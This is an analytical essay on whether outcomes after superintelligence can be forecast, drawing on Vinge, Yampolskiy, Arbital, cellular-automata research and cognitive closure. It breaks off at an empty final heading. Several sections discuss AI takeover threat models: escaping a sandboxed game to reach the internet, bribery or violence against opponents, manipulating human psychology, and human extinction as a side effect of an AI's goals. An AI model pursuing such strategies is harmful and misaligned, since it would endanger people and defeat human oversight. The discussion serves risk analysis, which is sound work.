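# Can anyone forecast what follows superintelligence? The limits of predicting utopia or extinction

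## The claim that the future after superintelligence cannot be forecast

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains of thought and planning. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes the 2014 definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on which this one is based. Among people who think someone will build such a system, some expect a world without disease or scarcity, some expect human extinction, and others hold that nobody can say what will follow. They argue that people cannot grasp the aims and methods of an AI far more able than any person, so forecasts of utopia and extinction are equally baseless. The best-known source of this position is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

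### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vinge first met the difficulty as a writer. He published a story called "Bookworm, Run!" in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, but never wrote what he considered the important sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He did once try something similar, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reproduces Vinge's account of the editor John Campbell's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Straightforward extrapolation of technology had led Vinge to a character he could not portray, and he thought every writer would have the same problem with a mind greater than a human one.

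He first called this drop a "singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. SF Dictionary's *Singularity* reprints the passage, in which he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world would still be intelligible.

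Vinge (1993) made the longer statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the paper, the "opaque wall across the future" is what writers of "hard" science fiction felt when they tried to tell particular stories about what technology may do. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future.

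He also gave a reason for expecting forecasts to fail. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two afterwards.

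Yet much of the same essay discusses what might follow superintelligence. Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as "one possibility" and then described others that he thought might be more frightening, such as minds of human ability serving as components inside larger ones. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a difference in quality, and he held that thinking about the strong kind gives "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world". He also named a likely central feature of such minds, communication at bandwidths far above speech or writing. These guesses are a kind of forecast, though he attached no numbers to them. Near the end of the essay, he wrote that he thought the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". That is a worry about how to judge the outcome, and it would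 remain even if somebody could describe the outcome exactly.

Vinge put the claim most strongly in a 1995 *Wired* interview, where he explained the word "singularity" by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Elon University has archived the interview in its collection of predictions.

### What Vinge conceded in 1998

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Vinge was used to hearing doubts that machines could ever match human minds, but he remarked in his replies that these commenters most often challenged his claim that the future after superintelligence is unknowable. Nick Bostrom argued that people could make sense of superhumans, and Michael Nielsen pointed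 to goals that no intelligence could attain. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept able people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who enforced it.

Vinge responded by reducing his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point only compares future advances with past ones, so someone can accept it fully and still think that humans will know a good deal about what follows, or enough to call one outcome more likely than another. Vinge called this the "mild form" of the claim and thought it very credible.

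Vinge did not abandon the stronger form of the claim, which his intuition still favoured, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. Even Vinge, the person most associated with the strong claim, therefore based it on intuition and on analogies with goldfish and distributed computer systems. He also thought that if superhuman intelligence arrived slowly, speculating about what it would be like would be "a matter of life and death", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can know nothing about it.

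The email discussion contains a further concession. Among the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) is a message of 16 September in which Vinge wrote that his two points left the form of the post-human environment entirely open. Speculation about it led him to conflicting scenarios, he said, and he regarded some as more likely than others. He then offered a ranking, while calling it foolish to bet:

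1. a very hard (that is, very sudden) takeoff from finely distributed computer systems;
2. no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software;
3. the amplification of human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and their machines into a larger organism.

This list shows little about whether the world after superintelligence can be forecast, because its entries are only routes to superhuman intelligence or a failure to get there. The remark about conflicting scenarios is more relevant because it concerns that later world. If humans knew nothing about that world, Vinge would have had no basis for thinking one picture of it more likely than another.

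Vinge accepted "prediction horizon", a point in time beyond which human minds cannot extrapolate, as part of what he had meant by "singularity". He compared it to the place in general relativity where a smooth, simple model stops working and a more complicated description is needed, and he denied that anything literally becomes infinite. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" and credited this one to Vinge, defining it as a future impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience". By that definition, the horizon depends on who is making the prediction. Michael Lorrey had made the same point on the 1998 list, arguing that people whose own intelligence was rising would see further and never reach the horizon. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might see it that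 way. He kept the word "singularity" anyway, because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

### Three schools under one word

Much of the argument about forecasting has gone wrong because people use "singularity" for different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted these claims into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, giving each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

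| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on its own progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind and far stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as clever could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
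| Intelligence explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that technology has improved will design still better minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits. |

Only the event-horizon school makes unpredictability its central thesis, and only in its strong claim. Its core claim, that the future will be very strange, is compatible with forecasting some things about that future. Yudkowsky complained that the three schools' core claims support one another while their strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's hardware trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. So does expecting a runaway explosion to remake the world within days and continue up to the limits of physics, because that predicts both the speed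 of the process and where it stops.

The meaning of the vocabulary has since shifted again. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that humanity was on "the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying four months later that humanity was already past it. In this usage the event horizon is a point of no return. Passing it means losing control, but this doesn't imply that the outcome is unpredictable. A thrown stone can't be called back, yet its path is easy to calculate. The two ideas often appear together, as in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI development after the singularity as "out of human control and hard to predict", though this is still a much weaker claim than saying that the future is unknowable.

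### What a forecast needs

To forecast what follows superintelligence, a forecaster needs a partition, which is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. The forecaster must also assign each outcome a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so that the credences add up to 1. These numbers need some basis, such as a record of similar cases or an understanding of the process that produces the outcome.

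*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than one year, a 50% chance that it will last less than four, and a 75% chance that it will last less than ten. These figures imply a 25% chance for each of four ranges (under one year, one to four, four to ten, and ten or more). The probabilities are widely spread, but they are still a forecast because they rule out near-certainty that the gap will be short.

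"Utopia or extinction" does not cover every possible outcome. *The apocalypse is near*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats extremely good and extremely bad outcomes as the likely ones and sums them up as "Utopia or a dystopia, heaven or hell". Vinge's 1993 essay includes futures that are hard to classify as either utopia or extinction, such as one in which unaltered humans survive and are treated benignly while their successors run the world. The list needs at least a third category for everything else, and "utopia" needs a definition strict enough to determine whether a given world qualifies.

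The credences at issue are also conditional ones. Write *S* for the event that someone builds a superintelligence and *E* for human extinction. Then

P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S).

The dispute over what follows superintelligence is about P(E | S), the credence in extinction given that a superintelligence exists. One person might put P(S), the credence that a superintelligence will exist, at 0.9 and P(E | S) at 0.1, while another puts them at 0.1 and 0.9. Leaving aside other causes, both would put the probability of extinction at 0.09, but they would disagree sharply about what a superintelligence would bring.

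The grounds for a forecast are the easiest part to fake. On the last day of the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter joked that he had discovered what would actually happen at the singularity by listing possibilities and flipping a coin. He claimed to have confirmed, for example, that a superintelligence really would be incomprehensible to humans. The joke works because he presents his answers as findings when he has no evidence for them.

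### Four ways to fail

People who describe the future after superintelligence as hidden behind a wall or horizon often conflate several different failures of prediction. One is the inability to predict what the AI will do, which is the basis of the strong event-horizon claim. Yudkowsky illustrated that claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level. The claim then extends this unpredictability to the future as a whole, but a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move may still expect it to win. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

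People might also fail to understand the AI's reasons. Failing to understand an AI and failing to predict it can each happen without the other. A commuter may know exactly when a neighbour leaves the house each morning without knowing why. A physicist who understands everything about a roulette wheel still cannot predict where the ball will land. Hal Finney observed on the 1998 list that insects live alongside humans without understanding them.

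Campbell's rejection letter concerns a different problem, the inability to imagine the outcome. A story needs particulars, such as what the amplified human notices, says and does next, but a forecast can be much less detailed. An insurer can estimate the probability that a house will burn down without being able to describe how the fire would unfold. Similarly, "no humans are alive in 2200" is a clear outcome even if nobody can picture how it would come about. Campbell may have been right that no one could write the story, but a forecaster could still estimate the likelihood of broad outcomes like this one.

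Finally, people may be able to list and describe the outcomes and still have no justification for assigning them any probabilities. This is the failure that would defeat a forecast, and the other three matter to forecasting only to the extent that they lead to it. It differs from wide uncertainty, in which a forecaster still has probabilities but spreads them over a great range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes wide uncertainty when it warns that, if growth is exponential or faster, the margins of error expand so quickly that the mean or median prediction may give decision-makers very little information.

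### Three premises and a conclusion

Vinge never set his position out as a formal argument. At full strength it would run like this:

1. What happens after superintelligence depends on what the superintelligence wants and does.
2. Humans cannot know or understand what it will want and do.
3. Nothing else supports a probability for any outcome.
4. So nobody can justify a probability for utopia or for extinction.

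The conclusion, line 4, does not follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. Premise 3 is the easiest to leave unstated, but it has to rule out the most sources of evidence: how people built the system, how its predecessors behaved, what physics allows, and what the builders were trying to achieve. Vinge's own essay is hard to reconcile with this premise. He wrote that humans, as the initiators, have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so to make things happen in less harmful ways, although he conceded that the right nudge might not be clear. If the initial conditions affect the result, what people know about those conditions is evidence about the result.

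Premise 2 covers both prediction and understanding, of both aims and actions, so defending one part of it does not defend the others. It also makes no allowance for partial prediction or understanding. Vinge's 1998 restatement supports only the premise that humans will understand less than they did about earlier advances. The natural conclusion from that premise is that forecasters should hold wider credences and trust them less.

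If the future after superintelligence cannot be forecast, the claim that extinction is unlikely is as unfounded as the claim that it is likely. Unpredictability is therefore no reason to dismiss the danger.

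## Predicting a smarter agent's moves and predicting the result

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the strong event-horizon claim, that only an equal mind could foresee what a superhuman one would do, into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
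3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. The supposition contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

### What the proof establishes

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. A forecaster who got nine out of ten decisions right would not refute this. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, although he expects it to do worst with superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. He also allows that people might learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty".

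Exact prediction also fails between equals, and forecasts of what people do are normally inexact. Two chess players of the same strength surprise each other in most games. Nobody can list the next hundred things a colleague will say, though it's usually safe to predict that the colleague will come to work.

The argument that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions could also make them assumes that the person predicts in time and by their own thinking. A reader's comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to find its exact moves. The game would be over long before they found the first one, so they could work out Deep Blue's moves without being able to play like it. A second computer running the same program would be fast enough, but the skill would be the computer's. This doesn't help much with predicting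 a superintelligence, because anyone who runs a copy to see what it will do has already built one.

The proof also doesn't cover the ability to judge a decision someone else has found. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a club player who would never have thought of a grandmaster's move can often see why it works once it is played. People who review a machine's plan before it acts need this weaker ability, and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show that they lack it.

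Arbital gives a more careful version of the claim, called Vinge's principle, which is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The condition matters because people already know the best play in some simple domains. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has learned to play properly can draw against a flawless opponent. The same entry notes that an AI less competent than a human can also be unpredictable if it searches options that humans rarely consider. Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence, but that rule fails in both cases.

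### Why no general method can predict every program

Yampolskiy also appeals to two ideas from computer science that seem to set harder limits. One is Rice's theorem, published in 1953, that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever perform some unsafe action. For any harmless program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then performs the unsafe action. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so the checker could tell whether any such P stops. Turing's result rules this out, so no such checker can exist.

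Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this reasoning that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Engineers want to know about particular programs, and a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also pointed to successes in formal verification, where researchers have proved that an operating system meets its specification.

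Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its operation. CSER answered that engineers could build one that doesn't. That answer is harder to apply now that AI agents routinely write and run code. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary agent that writes and runs code will run a dangerous program. They also prove that limits on memory and running time make the problem solvable in principle but intractable in practice. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the same kind of limit for arbitrary models and propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Whether anyone could build a superintelligence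 that way is an open question. CSER also conceded that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

None of these results is specific to superintelligence. Rice's theorem applies equally to accounting software, whose behaviour people predict well enough to run businesses on it, so the theorem can't be why superintelligence would end forecasting. Similar limits apply to the AI's own forecasts. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an algorithmic agent has no universal way to verify how far ahead its own predictions hold.

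### Predicting the large scale without the small

Yampolskiy also appeals to computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states, so finding its state after a million steps takes as much work as computing all million steps. If the world after superintelligence were like this, forecasting it might seem hopeless.

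In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether irreducibility blocks every kind of prediction. They used the simplest cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that update simultaneously at each step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

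For each rule, they grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and replaced every block with one coarse cell, which discards detail. They then looked for a new rule that would govern the coarse cells correctly. If *f* is the original rule, *g* the coarse rule and *C* the step that discards detail, the requirement for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t* is

C(f^(N·t)(a)) = g^t(C(a)).

Running the detailed system and then discarding detail must give exactly the same result as discarding detail first and then running the coarse system.

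Rule 146 shows how this can work. It produces patterns that look random, but Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This happens because three adjacent black cells under rule 146 can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. Solid black stretches therefore lose a cell at each end on every step, so anyone can predict that a stretch of 90 black cells will disappear within 45 steps without working out the disorderly pattern around it.

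Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether they failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. The successes include rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can and is therefore irreducible. One of its coarse descriptions is very simple, but it predicts only that a certain five-cell pattern, if present at the start, will never appear again. Rule 110 was their only proven case, among the 256 rules, of an irreducible system with a predictable coarse description, and they called that description's dynamics trivial. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argued that the chance of finding some coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks grow.

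Some features of a system can be predictable even when its details are not, but they may not be the features people care about, such as whether humans survive. With gases, physicists can predict features that matter to them. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure, volume and temperature follow a simple equation. This depends on the molecules' motions averaging out. An agent's actions needn't average out, because it selects them for their effects, so a forecaster has to find some other large-scale regularity, which the agent's goal might provide.

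### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

According to Arbital's account of Vingean uncertainty, a spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without foreseeing its moves. The account adds that as people become surer that a chess program is strong, they become less able to predict its next move and more confident that it will win.

Suppose a weak player must give a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and she can't tell which is best, so she gives each of them 5%. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. This player is certain to be calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will occur. Over 40 such turns, she would make 800 forecasts of 5%, and 40 of them would come true.

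A hypothetical second opponent, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the player assigned to Deep Blue's moves. She gives each possible next move a 5% chance for both opponents, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose, for simplicity, that on each of three turns only one of the 20 moves preserves a winning position, and that Deep Blue can find it but she can't. RandomBlue has a (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, chance of finding all three, while Deep Blue will find them almost every time. She assigns each move 5% because she doesn't know which is best. Those figures leave out her knowledge that Deep Blue will play the best move, whichever it is, which is what allows her to predict who will win.

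Her beliefs about the moves don't settle her beliefs about the result, even though the moves determine the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the rules of chess fix the consequences of every line of play, but no human can work them all out. A player with unlimited computing power would know which move was best and expect Deep Blue to make it, so the two opponents would no longer look alike to her.

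A surprising move also means opposite things from the two opponents. Suppose she improves a little and can rate some moves as more likely than others. She gives 40% to a sensible developing move and 1% to a move that gives up the queen, and her opponent gives up the queen. Deep Blue plays a move only when it rates that move above every other legal move, so if it made the sacrifice, her position is probably worse than she thought. RandomBlue would have made the same move only because it happened to pick the 1% option, and she could expect to win sooner.

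This inference needs independent reason to believe that the opponent is skilled. Someone who sees one strange move by an unknown player can't tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder. Likewise, strange behaviour by an AI may reflect a superior strategy or an ordinary error.

### Which conditions carry over to the open world

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the chess result to AIs that act in the real world in their supplement. They argue that the smarter these AIs are, the harder their actions are to predict, and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". The chess forecast relies on a known destination, fixed rules and a large difference in strength, and each of these conditions needs checking separately for a superintelligence.

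An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can predict little about the result. In antichess, a chess variant, players win by losing all their pieces. A spectator who knows that a program is superb, but not whether it is playing chess or antichess, can't predict whether it will finish with pieces left or with none. A superintelligence's goal may be similarly uncertain. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better".

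Some forecasting may still be possible. In the 1998 debate, quoted by Yampolskiy, Nick Bostrom reasoned that the creators of a superintelligence should be able to influence its values, which would then determine what the world looked like. He proposed listing the values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared, and predicting that the world would settle into a state that maximised one of them. This replaces an unknown goal with a short list of candidates, but it works only if the builders can give the system the values they intend. Arbital adds that people could recognise an alien machine as the work of intelligence from its pipes and superconducting cables, without knowing its purpose. Some of an agent's methods may be easier to guess than its aims, because most goals require energy and materials (an idea called instrumental convergence).

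The rules of chess limit what the players can do and how the game can end, but a chess game in the real world has far more possibilities. *Real is rich* lists some, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, switching pieces while nobody is looking, and shooting the opponent. These extra options generally favour the cleverer player, who is more likely to find the ones that work, so they strengthen the prediction that a superintelligence would achieve its goal.

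But they weaken predictions about everything else. In a board game, a win counts the same however the player achieves it, but in the world the method can matter more than the result to everyone nearby. If a forecaster knows only that one side will win, the opponent could either resign or die. Human extinction could be an AI's goal, but it could also be a side effect of pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with humans. Confidence that an AI will succeed isn't enough to predict its side effects. The forecaster also needs to know either that the goal covers human welfare or that most ways of reaching it have similar consequences for people.

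The size of the advantage also matters, and chess has a scale for it. In the Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76, and an 800-point lead gives about 0.99. Nobody has a comparable rating for power over world events, and superior intelligence may not always produce a large lead. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that many practical tasks contain irreducible uncertainty, so that even very capable AIs may not do much better at them than human experts.

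A bad starting position can also outweigh an advantage in skill. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player, restricted to legal moves, would lose to an average human who began with enough extra stones. Another commenter replies that people are giving AIs as many stones as they can. If several superintelligences with different goals opposed one another, even a very large advantage over humans would not determine the result, since none of them need be much stronger than the rest.

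### Winning by options that nobody would recognise

People can often recognise a good move that they couldn't have found, but not always. Arbital calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable when it can win by using facts that humans don't know, so that they wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century trying to predict how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. He might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. If he saw the blueprint of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to think it would work, because he wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

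There are two main reasons to expect a superintelligence to have strategies of this kind. The first is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, because people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. The second is that people in every age seem to have overestimated how much of nature they understood. But chemistry is understood well enough to rule out turning lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents, however clever the chemist. There is also some evidence against faster-than-light travel to places nobody has visited before, because that would make it even harder to explain why no alien civilisation has reached Earth.

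An agent can be uncontainable in one domain and fully predictable in another, as the tic-tac-toe example shows. Even in that example, the prediction covers only the game. According to Arbital, an AI that found a way to reach the internet from its tic-tac-toe computer could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

An AI may know things that people don't, which mostly weakens claims that something can't happen. "I can't see how an AI could do that" is therefore weak evidence, though "that would violate conservation of energy" is much stronger. Forecasts of results are less affected. A tenth-century observer who believed that his descendants would be rich, ingenious and fond of cool rooms could have predicted that they would have cool rooms without knowing how they would cool them. Whether people could understand an AI's strategy after a full explanation is a separate question, about what philosophers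 call cognitive closure.

### Limits that chaos and physics set

Some predictions are beyond any intelligence. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, argues this from chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Their example is the weather, where detailed simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about five each time the ball strikes one of the table's round disks. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²), enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. A more intelligent player gains little from better measurements, because predicting each additional bounce takes about five times the precision. Predicting another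 12 would take about 244 million times the precision, which the laws of physics may not allow.

Commenters on LessWrong strongly disputed the conclusion that chaos limits a superintelligence's power. Expert pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time among the disks. They score well by keeping the game predictable, as the AI Impacts article itself acknowledges. The longest reply adds that fast reactions can substitute for accurate forecasts, as when control systems confine the chaotic plasma in a fusion reactor without predicting its motion far ahead. Chaos is thus a better argument that an AI cannot foresee everything than that it cannot achieve its goals.

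Control of this kind can even help a human forecaster. It's hard to predict the temperature outside in three weeks, but easy to predict the temperature in a room with a working thermostat if you know the setting. Heninger and Johnson also note that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its details don't. But some chaotic systems can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start, and then even the statistics may be impossible to forecast.

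Physical law also allows some forecasts about what a superintelligence would or wouldn't do. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that one would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His forecast assumes that the agent wants to expand, but it doesn't require knowing the details of its plans. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns against assuming that a superintelligence would be omnipotent, or certain to cure ageing or upload human brains. Limits like these can rule out some of the more extravagant utopias. They do much less to rule out extinction, since killing every human would require no new physics.

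## Whether a superior mind could be beyond human understanding

A tenth-century man who could not understand an air conditioner's blueprint could have learned how it worked if somebody had taught him enough physics. People who call a superintelligence unintelligible usually mean that no amount of teaching would let humans understand its reasons. Such a limit would be a case of cognitive closure.

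### What cognitive closure would require

The philosopher of mind Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in 1989. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn argued that humans are closed to the answers to several old philosophical questions, including how a brain produces consciousness. He thought these questions had ordinary scientific answers, but that the human brain happened not to be equipped to find them.

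*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets three conditions for claiming that something is beyond human understanding. First, the obstacle must lie in the human mind. The region past the edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because a cleverer being on Earth couldn't observe it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which rules out a mere lack of time, money or interest. The linguist Noam Chomsky makes this distinction by calling the questions people could solve but haven't "problems" and those they never could "mysteries". Third, the obstacle must be complete, so that people have no way to arrive at a true description.

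Much of what people don't know about a superintelligence today reflects a lack of information rather than cognitive closure. They don't know how its builders will train it, or which company or government will build it first, and a far more intelligent forecaster with the same information might be unsure too. Closure would cover something narrower, such as an aim or a line of reasoning that depends on concepts no human could acquire. Because closure always concerns a particular property, people could be unable to grasp one of the AI's concepts and still understand many of the others.

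Vlerick and Boudry mainly object that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never find it intuitive, even if they had it. McGinn's evidence is largely that people find the link between brain and mind eerie and bewildering. That supports psychological closure, but he concludes that people can't reach the true theory, which is representational closure. Either kind can occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

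| | The theory people have, or would have, makes intuitive sense | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state the true theory** | The Earth moves round the Sun | Quantum superposition, perhaps |
| **People cannot state the true theory** | A satisfying but false theory, which is how McGinn sees materialist accounts of consciousness | Full closure, as with a dog and electrons |

According to quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this natural, yet physicists use the theory to describe subatomic particles accurately. What feels natural can also change. Vlerick and Boudry cite Robert McCauley's observation that the ideas that the Earth moves and that microscopic organisms can kill people once seemed just as contrary to common sense.

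Forecasting depends much more on whether people can represent a truth than on whether it feels natural to them. A person might find a superintelligence's aim bizarre and still state it in one sentence and work out some of its consequences. This doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could have aims that nobody could state. Vlerick and Boudry say they have refuted McGinn's argument that some truths are closed to human minds, but have not shown that none are.

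### Ants, chimpanzees and a staircase

The popular case for incomprehensible AI relies more on comparisons with animals than on McGinn's work. The blog Wait But Why argues that a chimpanzee can become familiar with humans and skyscrapers but can never realise that humans built the skyscrapers. Running its brain thousands of times faster wouldn't help, because it lacks the human capacities for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. The post pictures the intelligence of different species as a staircase. A machine two steps above humans would exceed them by as much as they exceed chimpanzees, and people couldn't comprehend its abilities even if it tried to explain them. A machine near the top would be to humans as humans are to ants. The post concludes that "there is no way to know" what a superintelligence will do or what the consequences for people will be.

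A few paragraphs later, though, the same post says Nick Bostrom may well be right that superintelligence is likely to lead either to human extinction or to lasting immortality for the species. This is a bold forecast of the consequences, since it leaves little probability for anything in between, and nobody could find it plausible while also believing that the consequences were unknowable.

The analogy also assumes that a superior mind would differ from a human's as a human's differs from a chimpanzee's. Nobody can explain a skyscraper to a chimpanzee in words, but people can explain things to one another, write the explanations down, and invent new terms when they need them. If language and abstract reasoning are only one step in a longer series, a superior mind could have a further capacity that people understand as little as chimpanzees understand skyscrapers. If language and abstract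 reasoning are enough to understand anything a mind can explain, a superior mind would differ from a human one only in speed and memory.

In email posts from 1998, Hal Finney responded to the analogy that a superior mind would be as far beyond human understanding as humans are beyond that of insects. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it means little to say that they don't understand humans. A fair comparison has to use something insects do have. He proposed the model of the world built into their behaviour, which lets a butterfly find flowers and escape predators. The question is then whether that model works as well on humans as it does on everything else.

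Finney thought it worked reasonably well. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid any large animal, which helps them because some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around humans, often to people's detriment. These insects predict only a small part of what people do, but it is the part their own behaviour depends on. By the same reasoning, humans could draw some simple conclusions about how a vastly superior mind will behave without coming close to following its thoughts. He suggested that Robin Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be such conclusions.

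Finney's examples are mostly species that did well, however, and many others did not. Ants that flee a descending foot will still carry poisoned bait back to the nest, because they have no concept of pest control, and this can destroy the colony. His reply shows that partial prediction is possible without understanding, but, as with the cellular automata, the predictable part may leave out what matters most. Humans have one advantage over ants because they can conceive of their own extinction and look for possible causes.

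### Deutsch's universal explainers

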